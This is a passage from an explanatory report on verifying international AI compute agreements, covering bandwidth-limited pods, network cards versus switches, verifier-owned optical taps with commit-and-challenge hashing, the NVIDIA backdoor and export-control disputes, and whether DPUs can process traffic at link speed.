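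They then assume that methods for training with less communication could cut the requirement 10,000-fold, to 13.1 megabytes per second. A limit of 1 megabit per second, or 125 kilobytes per second, is about a hundredth of that and still above what the pod needs to send text. They offer the limit as an illustration, and the margin for text is thin. A pod with chips twice as fast would need 170 kilobytes per second for its tokens, already over the limit, although they expect that compression could shrink the tokens to less than one bit each. Images and video would often exceed the limit, so pods that produce them would need a looser one and closer supervision.

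The slow setting also makes it impractical to load a model. Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing the fast setting occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. At 400 Gb/s the model would load in about 16 seconds, but a pod could send out a full set of gradients in the same time. That would permit one exchange every two days, compared with one every 6.2 seconds in the original run. They also suggest setting the limits separately for each direction. If only incoming traffic could use the fast setting, a pod could still load a model quickly, but sending out one set of gradients would take 75 days.

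Scher and Thiergart rate the scheme as highly feasible within two years. Its weak point is that traffic could bypass the throttled link. They want inspectors to monitor the networking equipment's supply chain, in case an approved slow cable is secretly a fast one, and suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal screen that blocks radio signals. The owner could also withdraw from the agreement and swap the equipment back. Scher and Thiergart see this as partly an advantage, because states may be more willing to sign if they can leave.

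### From the fixed set to the two-speed link

The idea builds on the manufacturer's fixed set, which Gabriel Kulp and colleagues proposed in a 2024 RAND report. Scher and Thiergart move the restriction from the chips into networking equipment, so it can apply to chips already in use, but the verifier then needs physical access to the data centre. Ansari similarly rates limits built into chips as speculative and limits in the surrounding infrastructure as near-term.

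Ansari also describes a related proposal from a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. It would have limited communication outside an authorised pod to less than 1 gigabyte per second. If that limit applied to each chip, a pod of 128 could send 128 gigabytes per second, almost exactly what Scher and Thiergart calculate for ordinary training of Llama 3.1 405B. A limit of this kind has to cover the pod as a whole, because a per-chip limit may not restrict training at all.

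In October 2022, US export regulators made a chip's interconnect bandwidth one of the tests for restricting it, and they dropped that test a year later, as National Law Review reported. The test applied to the sale of chips and did not limit bandwidth in a running cluster, so its removal is little evidence of whether pods would work.

Later proposals have kept the fixed set. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes it in a plan for pausing large training runs, but takes most of its mechanisms from Scher and Thiergart, so this isn't independent support. Ansari points out that nobody has worked out which bandwidth limits would stop frontier training and still permit other scientific computing. Scher and Thiergart's calculation compares training only with text inference, but a limit of 1 Mb/s would also make a climate simulation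 spread over several pods unusable.

### Switches and cards compared

The table uses the cluster of 2,048 GPUs from the start of this section.

| | Leaf switches | Network cards |
|---|---|---|
| Number of devices | 64 | 2,048, or 256 DPUs that manage them |
| Detail | Totals per port, counts between groups, samples of single transfers | Bytes sent to and received from each peer |
| Inspection | Ports and cables visible from outside | Cards inside every server |
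| Effect of one failure | Up to 32 cards lose their connection | One card or one server loses its connection |
| Hidden cable between two unlisted cards | Not visible | Not visible |

Cards give more detail than switches, except when the switches add gradients together in transit. Some InfiniBand switches can do this using an NVIDIA feature called SHARP. Each server then sends its gradients to a switch and receives the total back, so a byte count on the card may no longer show which servers exchanged data. The network's management software still has that information, because it sets up the switches and a separate key for each job. A list of the servers in each job would be more direct evidence of joint training than any byte count.

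Failures are a bigger concern in the middle of the network, most of all in the subnet manager. If the manager crashes, a standby can take over, and traffic generally continues in the meantime because the switches already have their forwarding tables. A wrong instruction from a working manager is worse, since it could cut off every machine in the subnet at once. An owner would have good reason to refuse a foreign government control of the manager, but might accept read-only access to its map of the subnet and its counters.

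Switches are somewhat easier to inspect than cards because there are fewer of them and their cabling is in the open, but they are no better at detecting a hidden cable. Inspectors would still have to check the servers for extra cards.

The hard limit on traffic between pods belongs in the middle of the network, preferably in equipment whose setting an inspector can see, because that limit depends least on the owner's passwords. Partitions suit a cloud company that has to keep a regulated tenant within an approved group of machines. Traffic budgets for individual pairs of servers belong on the cards, as does the encryption that ties an address to a particular machine. The leaf switches could then check the cards' reports, since the number of bytes a card reports sending should match the total on its switch port. If the switches and cards came from different manufacturers, an owner who wanted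 to hide a transfer would have to falsify both sets of records.

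## The case for taps that belong to the verifier

The owner controls both the cards and the switches, so some researchers propose collecting the evidence with separate devices that the verifier supplies. The main candidate is a network tap, which copies the traffic on a link for inspection. A tap doesn't route packets or decide which machines may communicate, so it can be much simpler than a DPU.

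Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes this idea furthest in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. The paper proposes taps with one fixed function that nobody can reprogram. Experts could check all of a tap's logic, attackers would have no software to exploit, and only hashes would leave it. Other machines would do the complicated analysis later. A DPU is close to the opposite, because it runs whatever software the operator installs.

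Rival states would also have to worry about sabotaged chips. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuitry, and even an electron microscope would very probably miss the change. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a treaty could trust, but by Cankaya's account, they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya advises the field to put much less effort into finding a mutually trusted processor, and to design systems that don't need one.

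### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and lists network taps among six largely independent layers of verification. One layer uses security features inside AI chips. Two use external devices, one with network taps and the other with analogue sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. A full version of any layer could verify compliance alone, so a state that used several would still have evidence if one failed.

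An owner-run DPU sits outside the AI chip, as a tap does, but the taps that Baker and colleagues describe are devices that both sides have vetted. Taps are attractive mainly because inspectors could add them to AI chips already in use, including insecure ones.

Baker and colleagues expect that owners could get around the chip, tap and sensor layers until research advances substantially. They think the layers that rely on people could give some assurance with little preparation. The missing pieces for taps include suitable hardware, small computing clusters that both sides can guard, and a way to confirm from captured traffic that a cluster ran only the work its owner declared.

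### Commit now, challenge later

A tap that sent the verifier a full copy of the traffic would expose the owner's models and its customers' conversations. A commit-and-challenge protocol avoids this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a version for traffic between a data centre and the outside world.

The tap collects a fixed number of packets, computes a hash of their contents and sends the hash to the verifier. Both sides timestamp the hash when they receive it, so the tap sends nothing else. The owner stores the contents and a record of which requests each hash covers. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the owner must deliver the matching data to a sealed facility. Computers there check that the data produce the committed hash, repeat the declared computation and compare the results. The verifier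 learns only whether the check passed.

Suppose each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. One user's question produces an answer of 120 tokens, and the next question produces an answer of 70. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the other 40 tokens go into the next hash. If the verifier challenges the first hash, the owner submits both questions and both answers. The facility runs the model again, rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes them. A single different token would produce a different hash.

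An owner who can't supply data that match a hash fails the check outright. If the data match the hash but the repeated computation gives a different answer, the owner may have lied, or there may have been a technical fault. The two sides would need an agreed procedure for finding out which.

Random checks can be effective even when they cover a tiny share of the traffic. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 0.1% of records false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding one, however much traffic there is. The chance falls to about 27% if only 0.01% are false. The formula assumes that checking a false record always exposes it.

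Sampling works best against owners who want to stay in the agreement, because they have to escape detection every time they cheat. It does little to deter an owner who is prepared to be caught.

Storage appears affordable. As an upper bound, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the owner of 100,000 GPUs would have to store about 1,260 petabytes for a year's traffic. The hard drives would cost roughly €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost.

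A hash that covers too few tokens does not keep them private. A model's vocabulary has only about 200,000 tokens, so a verifier could hash every one in advance and recognise any hash that covered a single token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could work out a sequence of up to about seven tokens from its hash within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing many packets together.

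### Inside the sealed facility

Cankaya would put the facility inside the owner's data centre, so that confidential data never leave the site. It would contain at least three small clusters with no connection to other networks: one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each would check the same data independently, and no result would leave the facility unless the results matched. The facility might fit in three racks.

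Repeating the computation takes fast AI chips, which neither side can fully vet. Cankaya proposes that a small, trusted computer give these chips the inputs but withhold the output that the owner declared, so that a sabotaged chip can't fake a match.

The repeated computation also has to be exact. AI chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. The owner would therefore have to record the hardware, the software versions, how the model was split across chips and how many requests the chips processed together. Cankaya has reproduced results exactly for a model with four billion parameters, using an emulator that is not yet efficient.

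Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the facility, because they prove cryptographically that a computation was correct without revealing its private data. They are still slow. One system took 803 seconds on an A100 GPU to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Cankaya treats the proofs as a second option in case they mature.

### How an optical splitter removes the need for a shared chip

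If the verifier builds the tap, the owner has to worry that it secretly sends out more than hashes. If the tap is an optical splitter, the owner can check. In the simplest kind, the manufacturer fuses the glass cores of two fibres so that some of the light passes from one into the other. The splitter has no software or memory, and either side can examine it under a microscope or send it to a laboratory.

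A splitter on the tap's outgoing fibre gives the owner a copy of everything the tap sends. The owner has the original traffic, so it can compute the same hashes and compare them with the tap's. The signal then passes through the owner's repeater, which converts the light into electrical bits and sends them on as new light on a fixed schedule, so that only the bits get through.

The repeater could alter the hashes, so a second splitter after it returns a copy to the verifier's device, which compares the copy with the hashes it sent. Each side therefore has to trust only its own chips and the glass splitters, which both sides can inspect. This is the design's main advantage over a DPU, whose attestation gives little assurance to a government that distrusts the manufacturer.

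Cankaya has not settled how a device would securely raise an alarm if the two sides' records disagreed, or how to install and power the taps safely.

### The gateway device and its remaining leaks

Cankaya and colleagues combine these parts in a Secure Gateway Device. All traffic between the data centre and the outside world passes through the device, which usually sits just inside the point where internet encryption ends. A large site would probably need many, perhaps one per pod.

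The gateway hashes packet contents for the verifier. It also limits what a dishonest owner could send out unnoticed, by releasing packets on a fixed schedule and replacing header values that the owner could otherwise choose. Some replacements must be random, and neither side can be allowed to pick them, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's. Both then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them. Splitters let both sides confirm that the gateway used the right result.

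So far the evidence for the gateway is a Python simulation that ran at about 39 Mb/s. By the paper's upper estimate, a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would send out about 320 Gb/s, roughly 8,000 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues have not tested the design in hardware and acknowledge that it still needs empirical validation. They expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months.

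Individual parts of the design have better support. Other researchers have cleaned traffic in a similar way at 100 Gb/s with a programmable switch. For hashing, Cankaya and colleagues propose field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that are harder to sabotage at the factory because the buyer configures their circuits after manufacture. They calculate that a mid-range FPGA could hash about 410 Gb/s with 13% of its logic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) report in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* that two organisations, Ulyssean and Amodo, have built prototypes of physical taps. But none of this work tests the complete gateway against an owner trying to defeat it.

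Some leakage would remain. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the largest part at about 0.1 bit per token the data centre sends out. For 200,000 GPUs at full output, that is about 40 Mb/s in the worst case, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The estimate assumes that the owner controls all the output. The design sets no limit on hidden communication into the data centre.

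More exact replay could greatly reduce the outgoing leak. Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, roughly estimates a leak of 100 bits per second for 100,000 GPUs under strict controls, and wants the estimate tested on real data-centre traffic. An efficiently encoded token takes 16 to 32 bits, so a leak of 0.1 bit per token would let an owner secretly send out answers equal to about 0.3 to 0.6% of its declared output, while 100 bits per second would carry only a few tokens a second.

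### Traffic and cost estimates

Cankaya's feasibility note, last updated in April 2026, compares the traffic on different networks for a unit of 32 servers with 256 GPUs. The north-south estimate uses token rates that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published for its own servers. At those rates, the unit would generate about 385,000 tokens per second. Each token takes about 250 bytes once the software has packaged it for the user, so the north-south traffic would be about 0.77 Gb/s.

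The unit's scale-out links have a capacity of 204.8 terabits per second (Tb/s), based on eight switches with 64 ports of 400 Gb/s each. That is about 266,000 times the north-south figure, although this ratio compares the full capacity of one network with the expected traffic on another.

The difference largely determines what a verifier can afford to record:

| Where the taps go | What they would record | Estimated upfront cost, as a share of the data centre |
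|---|---|---|
| Links to the outside world | Hashes of all traffic | Under 0.01% |
| Storage network | Hashes of all traffic | About 0.3–0.5% |
| Scale-out network | Random samples | About 0.2–1.5% |

These estimates cover the cost of materials but not physical security. The north-south figure is $885,000 for a data centre with 200,000 GPUs that cost about $9.3 billion. Cankaya had no data on the total traffic crossing a real data centre's boundary, so this figure allows for 100 times the estimated user traffic. Even with that allowance, round-the-clock guards could easily cost more than the taps.

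On the scale-out network, Cankaya would put a splitter on every link and use an optical switch to connect one randomly chosen link at a time to the recording equipment. Recording 0.01% of the unit's capacity would produce about 20 Gb/s. The owner couldn't predict which link would be recorded next, and each sample would be distinctive because a block of gradients depends on the model and training data. The owner would label each transfer with its job, layer and training step so the sealed facility could repeat the relevant part of the run.

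Splitters are less certain to work here than at the data centre's boundary. Many links have little light to spare, and Cankaya expects diverting 10% of the light to measurably increase failures across a large fleet. Splitters also can't tap the copper cables that carry a growing share of traffic inside racks.

The supply of optical switches is another constraint. Covering the 100 million H100-equivalent chips that the research group Epoch AI projects for 2027 would take about 390,000 switches, but manufacturers made only about 10,000 in 2023. Cankaya therefore suggests starting with links to the outside world, adding storage taps within about a year, and extending coverage to the scale-out network over several years.

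### Observation without enforcement

A passive tap cannot stop a packet, so a training run that breaks an agreement could finish before a random check exposed it. The other parties would then have to decide how to respond. But taps may be easier to accept for the same reason, since they would not give a foreign government a switch that could halt the owner's work. Baker and colleagues urge caution about verification tools that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

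The gateway is different because traffic passes through it, so a fault could cut off the servers behind it. Cankaya estimates that a 256-GPU unit answering users' questions could earn about $100,000 a day, so the owner has good reason to demand spare equipment.

Taps at the boundary also don't directly prevent secret work inside the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the taps mainly make it harder to get the results out. An owner could train a forbidden model, leave it inside, and quit the agreement once it was ready. To catch this, the verifier would have to check whether the declared work accounted for nearly all of the cluster's computing capacity, or sample the traffic between servers. Neither method would find a data centre that the owner had never declared.

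The approach also depends on guarding the site because, as with cards and switches, one hidden link could defeat it. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the taps' cabling, the people who enter and the equipment they touch. Sensors would scan for suspicious radio or acoustic signals, and inspectors would examine random samples of the optical parts.

Stock exchanges offer a partial precedent. Deutsche Börse has used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp trading traffic, partly to meet European record-keeping rules. This shows that the recording technology works. But the exchange runs the taps on its own network, not one owned by the traders, so the precedent doesn't show whether the technology would work in a building that the inspected party controls.

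### How a defender of DPUs could reply

A defender of DPUs could argue that taps collect more evidence than some agreements need, since traffic volume alone may distinguish training from inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this on two servers with two GPUs each, and measured about 1 gigabyte per second between the servers during training and about 10 kilobytes per second during inference. Counting bytes doesn't require stored conversations, exact replay or a sealed facility, and a DPU can also block traffic above a limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo has built a prototype of such a limit using DPUs.

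However, their monitoring software ran on the servers it measured, so the experiment shows a difference in traffic but does not show that an owner could not falsify the count. Cankaya also considers such totals too coarse to detect secret AI development or forbidden uses of an approved model. The choice therefore depends partly on what the agreement restricts. Checking a cap on large training runs might require only byte counts, while checking a ban on particular uses of AI would require evidence about individual computations.

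Cards could also cover more traffic, since a DPU could count all the bytes on the links it manages, while Cankaya's sampler would record 0.01%. If inspectors are going to guard the taps and cables anyway, they could guard the cards too.

Guarding a card is harder, though, because the owner's staff need it for other work and have to keep updating it. A guard can stop them from replacing the card but can't see what a new version of its software does. The verifier could use its own taps to count bytes on randomly chosen links, then compare the totals with the cards' signed reports. This would test the reports' accuracy without storing any packet contents.

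## The case against network hardware that outsiders can govern

Objectors think nobody should build cards, switches or taps that let an outsider monitor or limit traffic inside a data centre, especially if the hardware can also stop a cluster. A card accepts any command with a valid signature, so a control built for a regulator would also work for a thief or a rival state that stole the signing key. Foreign customers would also have to trust the vendor's government never to use the control, and those who didn't would buy from someone else.

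NVIDIA's August 2025 statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* makes this case about GPUs. It objects to built-in controls that could disable a chip without the user's knowledge and consent, and calls them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". NVIDIA accepts phone features that find or wipe a lost device, because they are optional and the user controls them.

By NVIDIA's standard, most of what a DPU does is acceptable. NVIDIA sells cards that can cut a server off from the network, but the operator holds the passwords. The same card would fail that standard if a regulator held a key and could use it without the operator's consent.

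The damage from a stolen key could be large, because the servers in a training run usually wait for each other at every step. Someone who blocked one card in a cluster of 10,000 servers could stall the whole job until engineers removed that server and restarted from a checkpoint. Blocking a different card every hour would make the cluster almost useless for training.

NVIDIA's main precedent is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency (NSA) introduced in 1993. Government agencies would keep copies of its keys so that investigators could decrypt calls. The chip's best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, helped users shut the government out but didn't help hackers listen in, so the precedent is as much a warning about dishonest owners as about hackers. Each call carried a record that investigators needed to find the key, and only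 a 16-bit checksum protected that record. After about 65,000 random attempts, a user could expect to find a false record that the receiving chip would accept.

A Greek case fits NVIDIA's argument better. Vodafone's telephone exchanges there contained wiretapping functions designed for police use. In 2004 and 2005, intruders secretly activated them and listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

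### China's accusation and the purchasing bans

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, an AI chip the company designed to comply with US export limits. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) connected the summons to calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. This supports the objectors, because a proposal that Congress had not passed was already making the regulator suspicious of chips without the proposed function.

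The regulator demanded an explanation and supporting documents, but its announcement contained no technical evidence of a backdoor. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that Chinese law does not typically treat a summons as a penalty. It also quotes NVIDIA's statement from the same evening that its chips have no backdoors and give nobody remote access or control. The accusation remains unproven, and customers can't fully check NVIDIA's denial because they don't have the chip's complete design.

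Chinese authorities then restricted purchases, mostly through private instructions that journalists learned about from unnamed sources. By 12 August, they had discouraged various companies from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In September, the internet regulator told companies including Alibaba to stop testing NVIDIA's RTX Pro 6000D chip and cancel their orders. Early reports described a ban on all of NVIDIA's AI chips, but Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) corrected this after the Financial Times removed the word "all" from its story.

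Global Trade Alert (2025), which tracks trade policy, lists further reported measures, including a ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres in November 2025, limits on buying NVIDIA's H200 in January 2026, and import restrictions on a gaming chip in May 2026. *China's AI chip buyers turn from Nvidia to local suppliers* (Li, 2026) reported that by July, Chinese companies were moving more of their spending on AI accelerators to domestic suppliers.

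It is hard to say how much of this shift came from fear of backdoors. China also wants to build up its own chip industry. One measure on the same list reportedly requires chipmakers to use 50% domestic equipment, which would not keep backdoors out of NVIDIA's products. US export controls also pushed buyers in the same direction by making supplies unreliable.

The buyers' behaviour suggests that many were less worried than their government. Before the regulator intervened, several companies had indicated they would buy tens of thousands of RTX Pro 6000Ds, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that NVIDIA still made $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged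 to senators in December 2026 that smugglers were bringing computers with NVIDIA chips into China. Some buyers evidently wanted the chips enough to accept both the legal risk and whatever risk of a backdoor they saw.

### The US bills and NVIDIA's change of position

The main American proposal is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. According to Faisal, it would require the Commerce Department to make rules for tracking exported AI chips or checking inventories of them, so that officials could catch diverted shipments. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill's mandates as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could implement the mandates, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker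 Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). His account rests on conversations because NVIDIA put nothing in writing.

The drafted options include inspections, statements by companies, and signals from the chip. In the last option, a server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply after one millisecond shows that the chip is within 100 kilometres. Delays in network equipment make the estimate less precise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell which country most chips are in, but not which of them are training a model together.

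On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) describes this as his first signal of support. According to Faisal, Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. None of the three bills was law by 5 December. A mandate to count or block cluster traffic through network cards would go much further than the Chip Security Act, whose main requirement concerns where chips are.

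Three days before Scott's announcement, NVIDIA said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. NVIDIA introduced it in 2025 and says it already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, but has given no start date for the requirement. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool is free and that NVIDIA's wider compliance measures will affect its partners in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

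NVIDIA can argue that this is consistent with its August 2025 statement, because customers know about the software and it isn't a hardware kill switch. But a customer who has to install the software to keep buying from NVIDIA has consented only in a weak sense. The requirement also weakens the claim that buyers will refuse any product that reports to an outsider, although NVIDIA's strong market position may leave these companies little choice.

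### Tampering and accusation in network equipment

The US government carried out the best-documented case of tampering with network equipment. In May 2014, the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal 2010 NSA document describing how the agency intercepted shipments of routers, servers and other network devices. Staff opened the boxes, installed tracking or surveillance implants, resealed the packaging and sent the devices on to their targets. A photograph showed them opening a Cisco box.

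The document is strong evidence of the practice because it is the agency's own account, but it doesn't show that Cisco helped or knew. John Chambers, then Cisco's chief executive, wrote to President Obama to complain, and the company later offered to ship some equipment to unrelated addresses to make interception harder. Even if a vendor keeps its promise not to install backdoors, someone else could tamper with the product after it leaves the factory. Attestation could expose changed firmware on a network card, but it might miss an extra chip that left the firmware unchanged.

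Cisco also lost business in China. Reuters reported in February 2015 that the number of Cisco products on a central government purchasing list had fallen from 60 in 2012 to none by late 2014. Nearly all the products added over the same period came from local suppliers. The change began before Greenwald published the document, so the interceptions can't be the only cause. Industrial policy probably played a part then, as it does now.

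The accusations against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, have gone further than the public evidence. In 2012, a US congressional committee warned companies against using its equipment but published no proof that the equipment had been used for espionage. In 2020, US officials said that Huawei could secretly get into phone networks through the access points built for police wiretaps. Huawei denied this, and the officials published no technical evidence.

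The most detailed public examination comes from a British centre that opened in 2010 to inspect Huawei's equipment and source code. In 2019 its oversight board reported serious defects and said it could give only limited assurance about the risks. Britain's cybersecurity agency did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. For much of the equipment, the inspectors couldn't confirm that the code they read matched the software running in British networks.

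The UK decided in 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by the end of 2027, partly because new US sanctions had made the company's future supply of chips harder to assess. In 2022 US regulators stopped authorising new Huawei equipment for sale. Both governments acted without public proof of a backdoor. A foreign government could likewise restrict a network card that outsiders can govern, even if the card did only what its published rules allowed.

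Documents that newspapers published in 2014 indicated that the NSA had broken into Huawei's servers, partly to learn how to exploit the company's products. The NSA would not have needed Huawei's cooperation. A company that held a regulator's signing keys for network cards would be an even more attractive target.

### Mellanox and the origin of BlueField

The dispute over Mellanox is the most relevant, because NVIDIA's BlueField cards come from this Israeli company's product line. NVIDIA bought Mellanox in 2020 for about $7 billion. China's market regulator approved the purchase that April with seven conditions, two of which it kept confidential. The public conditions required NVIDIA to keep supplying Chinese customers.

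The regulator opened an investigation in December 2024, and in September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that NVIDIA had broken competition law and the conditions of the approval. Two days later, *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges* (Gordon, 2025) described the order to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D as NVIDIA's second setback in China within days. NVIDIA said it complied with the law. In November 2025, the White House said China had agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies. The case concerns competition and the terms of supply, and isn't evidence that anyone tampered with the cards.

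On 2 December 2026, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, claimed that NVIDIA had won approval for the Mellanox deal partly by agreeing not to move critical technology to the United States. The News International's *Nvidia kept tech out of US for China Mellanox deal* (2026) traces the claim to a closed-door interview with NVIDIA's general counsel, Tim Teter.

Moolenaar did not identify the technology or say whether the promise still applied, and NVIDIA declined to comment. ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval* (2026) reports that Reuters could not establish whether the promise was one of the two confidential conditions. Even without Moolenaar's claim, the confidential conditions are a problem for a verifier, who would want to know every promise the cards' manufacturer had made to other governments.

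### Chinese companies already have their own cards

Large Chinese cloud companies that distrust BlueField have alternatives. In 2017 Alibaba introduced its own system for moving cloud functions onto dedicated cards, and in 2022 it announced a new processor for the job, the CIPU. In September 2025 it presented a 128-chip AI server with a second-generation CIPU and its own high-speed network cards. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 AI chips, uses the company's own Qingtian cards for general cloud traffic. The system's RDMA traffic leaves through network interfaces on the AI chips, so a scheme that relied on separate cards would not cover it. The Beijing start-up YUSUR also sells DPU chips.

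This shows that substitution is possible, but it is weak evidence that fear of outside control causes it. Alibaba started years before the H20 dispute, probably for the same reasons as other cloud companies, cost and isolation. Li's report of buyers leaving NVIDIA is about AI accelerators, not network cards, and no public sales figures appear to isolate the effect of backdoor fears on demand for the cards.

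The availability of other cards still limits what one government could achieve alone. If Washington required a regulator's key in every BlueField card, Alibaba and Huawei could keep using their own cards, and the rule would mainly affect countries that depend on American suppliers. A treaty between the United States and China would have to cover cards made in both countries, and each side would worry about the other's cards.

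### Four ways to reduce the danger

One reply to the objectors is to publish the designs, so that buyers can search for hidden functions like those the H20 was accused of having. The open-source SmartNIC *SCENIC* shows that researchers can build a 200 Gb/s card this way. Openness might also reassure some buyers who would otherwise leave, but it doesn't prove that the factory followed the published design or that nobody altered the card in transit, and it doesn't stop a thief who has a valid key.

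Inspection can help show whether the delivered device matches the published design. Inspectors could choose cards at random on arrival, take some apart and compare their firmware with an approved version. They would have some chance of finding implants like those the NSA described. But Britain's experience with Huawei shows that inspectors need software they can rebuild exactly from its source code, and that they have to repeat the work for every update. Even then, they may find many ordinary defects without being able to rule out a deliberate one.

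A third option is to let the cards report but give the regulator no remote off switch. A thief with the reporting key could read or forge reports but couldn't use that key to stop a training run. This answers the kill-switch objection, provided the reporting software has no permission to change the card's traffic rules. Otherwise, an attacker who took over the software could block traffic with the same circuits the operator uses for a firewall. Passive taps avoid this risk. Reporting alone does not answer the objection about spying, since a foreign government would still learn something about the owner's work.

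The cards could accept a new restriction only after several parties had signed it, which would stop a thief or the vendor's government from acting alone. Baker and colleagues suggest this kind of safeguard for tools that can enforce rules. It works only if the parties have different interests. The Clipper plan split each chip's key between two agencies, but both belonged to the US government, so a foreign customer had little reason to feel protected by the split.

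If policies need several parties' consent, there also has to be a rule for what the cards do when a policy expires before everyone has signed a new one. If the cards block all traffic, any required signer can shut the cluster down by refusing to renew the policy. If they allow all traffic, an owner can escape the limit by delaying the renewal. Keeping the last agreed policy in force avoids both problems for a while, but any mistake in it also remains until everyone agrees to correct it.

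None of these measures stops a buyer from choosing an ungoverned card. A treaty could, if all the main producing countries applied the same rule. A single supplier could too, if its customers had no good substitute, as may be the case for NVIDIA and the neoclouds. The objectors' case is therefore strongest against a secret or unilateral off switch, and much weaker against a published reporting function that both sides of an agreement adopt.

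## Whether a card can keep up with 400 and 800 gigabit links

A reporting function would be useless if the card couldn't run it at link speed, even if every government accepted it. Whether BlueField-3 can keep up at 400 Gb/s and BlueField-4 at 800 Gb/s depends mostly on how much of each packet the card has to process.

To count or filter packets, the card reads only the headers and looks them up in a table, so a long packet takes about as much work as a short one. Hashing and encryption take more work because the card has to process every byte. Interpreting the contents, for example to tell gradients from a copy of a finished model, requires reading the data and then analyzing it.

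### Packets per second and bytes per second

The smallest Ethernet frame is 64 bytes, and the start signal and gap that go with each frame take up as much time on the link as another 20 bytes. That makes 84 bytes, or 672 bits, so a 400 Gb/s link can carry about 595 million of these frames per second. An RDMA packet with a 4,096-byte payload takes up about 4,178 bytes with its headers, so the same link can carry only about 12 million per second.

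| Packet | At 400 Gb/s | At 800 Gb/s | Time per packet at 400 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size, 64 bytes | 595 million per second | 1,190 million per second | 1.7 nanoseconds |
| 1,024-byte payload | 44 million per second | 89 million per second | 23 nanoseconds |
| 4,096-byte payload | 12 million per second | 24 million per second | 84 nanoseconds |

Training traffic is usually close to the bottom row. RDMA cuts gradients into packets as large as the network's settings allow, up to 4,096 bytes of payload. The 5-gigabyte swap in the earlier worked example would take about 1.2 million packets. Engineers also have a performance reason to avoid small transfers. *Communication Offloading on SmartNIC DPUs*, a 2026 paper on BlueField-3, notes that every operation has a fixed overhead in the card and the switches, so larger messages generally improve throughput.

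Large packets make counting and filtering much easier, but they don't help with hashing or encryption, which have to process every byte. A full 400 Gb/s link delivers 50 gigabytes per second whatever the packet size, and an 800 Gb/s link delivers 100. Links carry traffic in both directions at once, and training uses both, so a card that checks both sent and received traffic has to do twice as much work.

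### Counting and filtering in hardware

BlueField-3 can count and filter packets in its embedded switch. NVIDIA's *Virtual Switch on DPU* explains that the packets then don't have to pass through the Arm cores. *Towards Simple Models of Complex SmartNICs* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) models which part of a card should do which task. In its model, the embedded switch can handle matching, rate metering and counting. More complicated work, such as estimating how many different machines have contacted a server, has to go to programmable cores.

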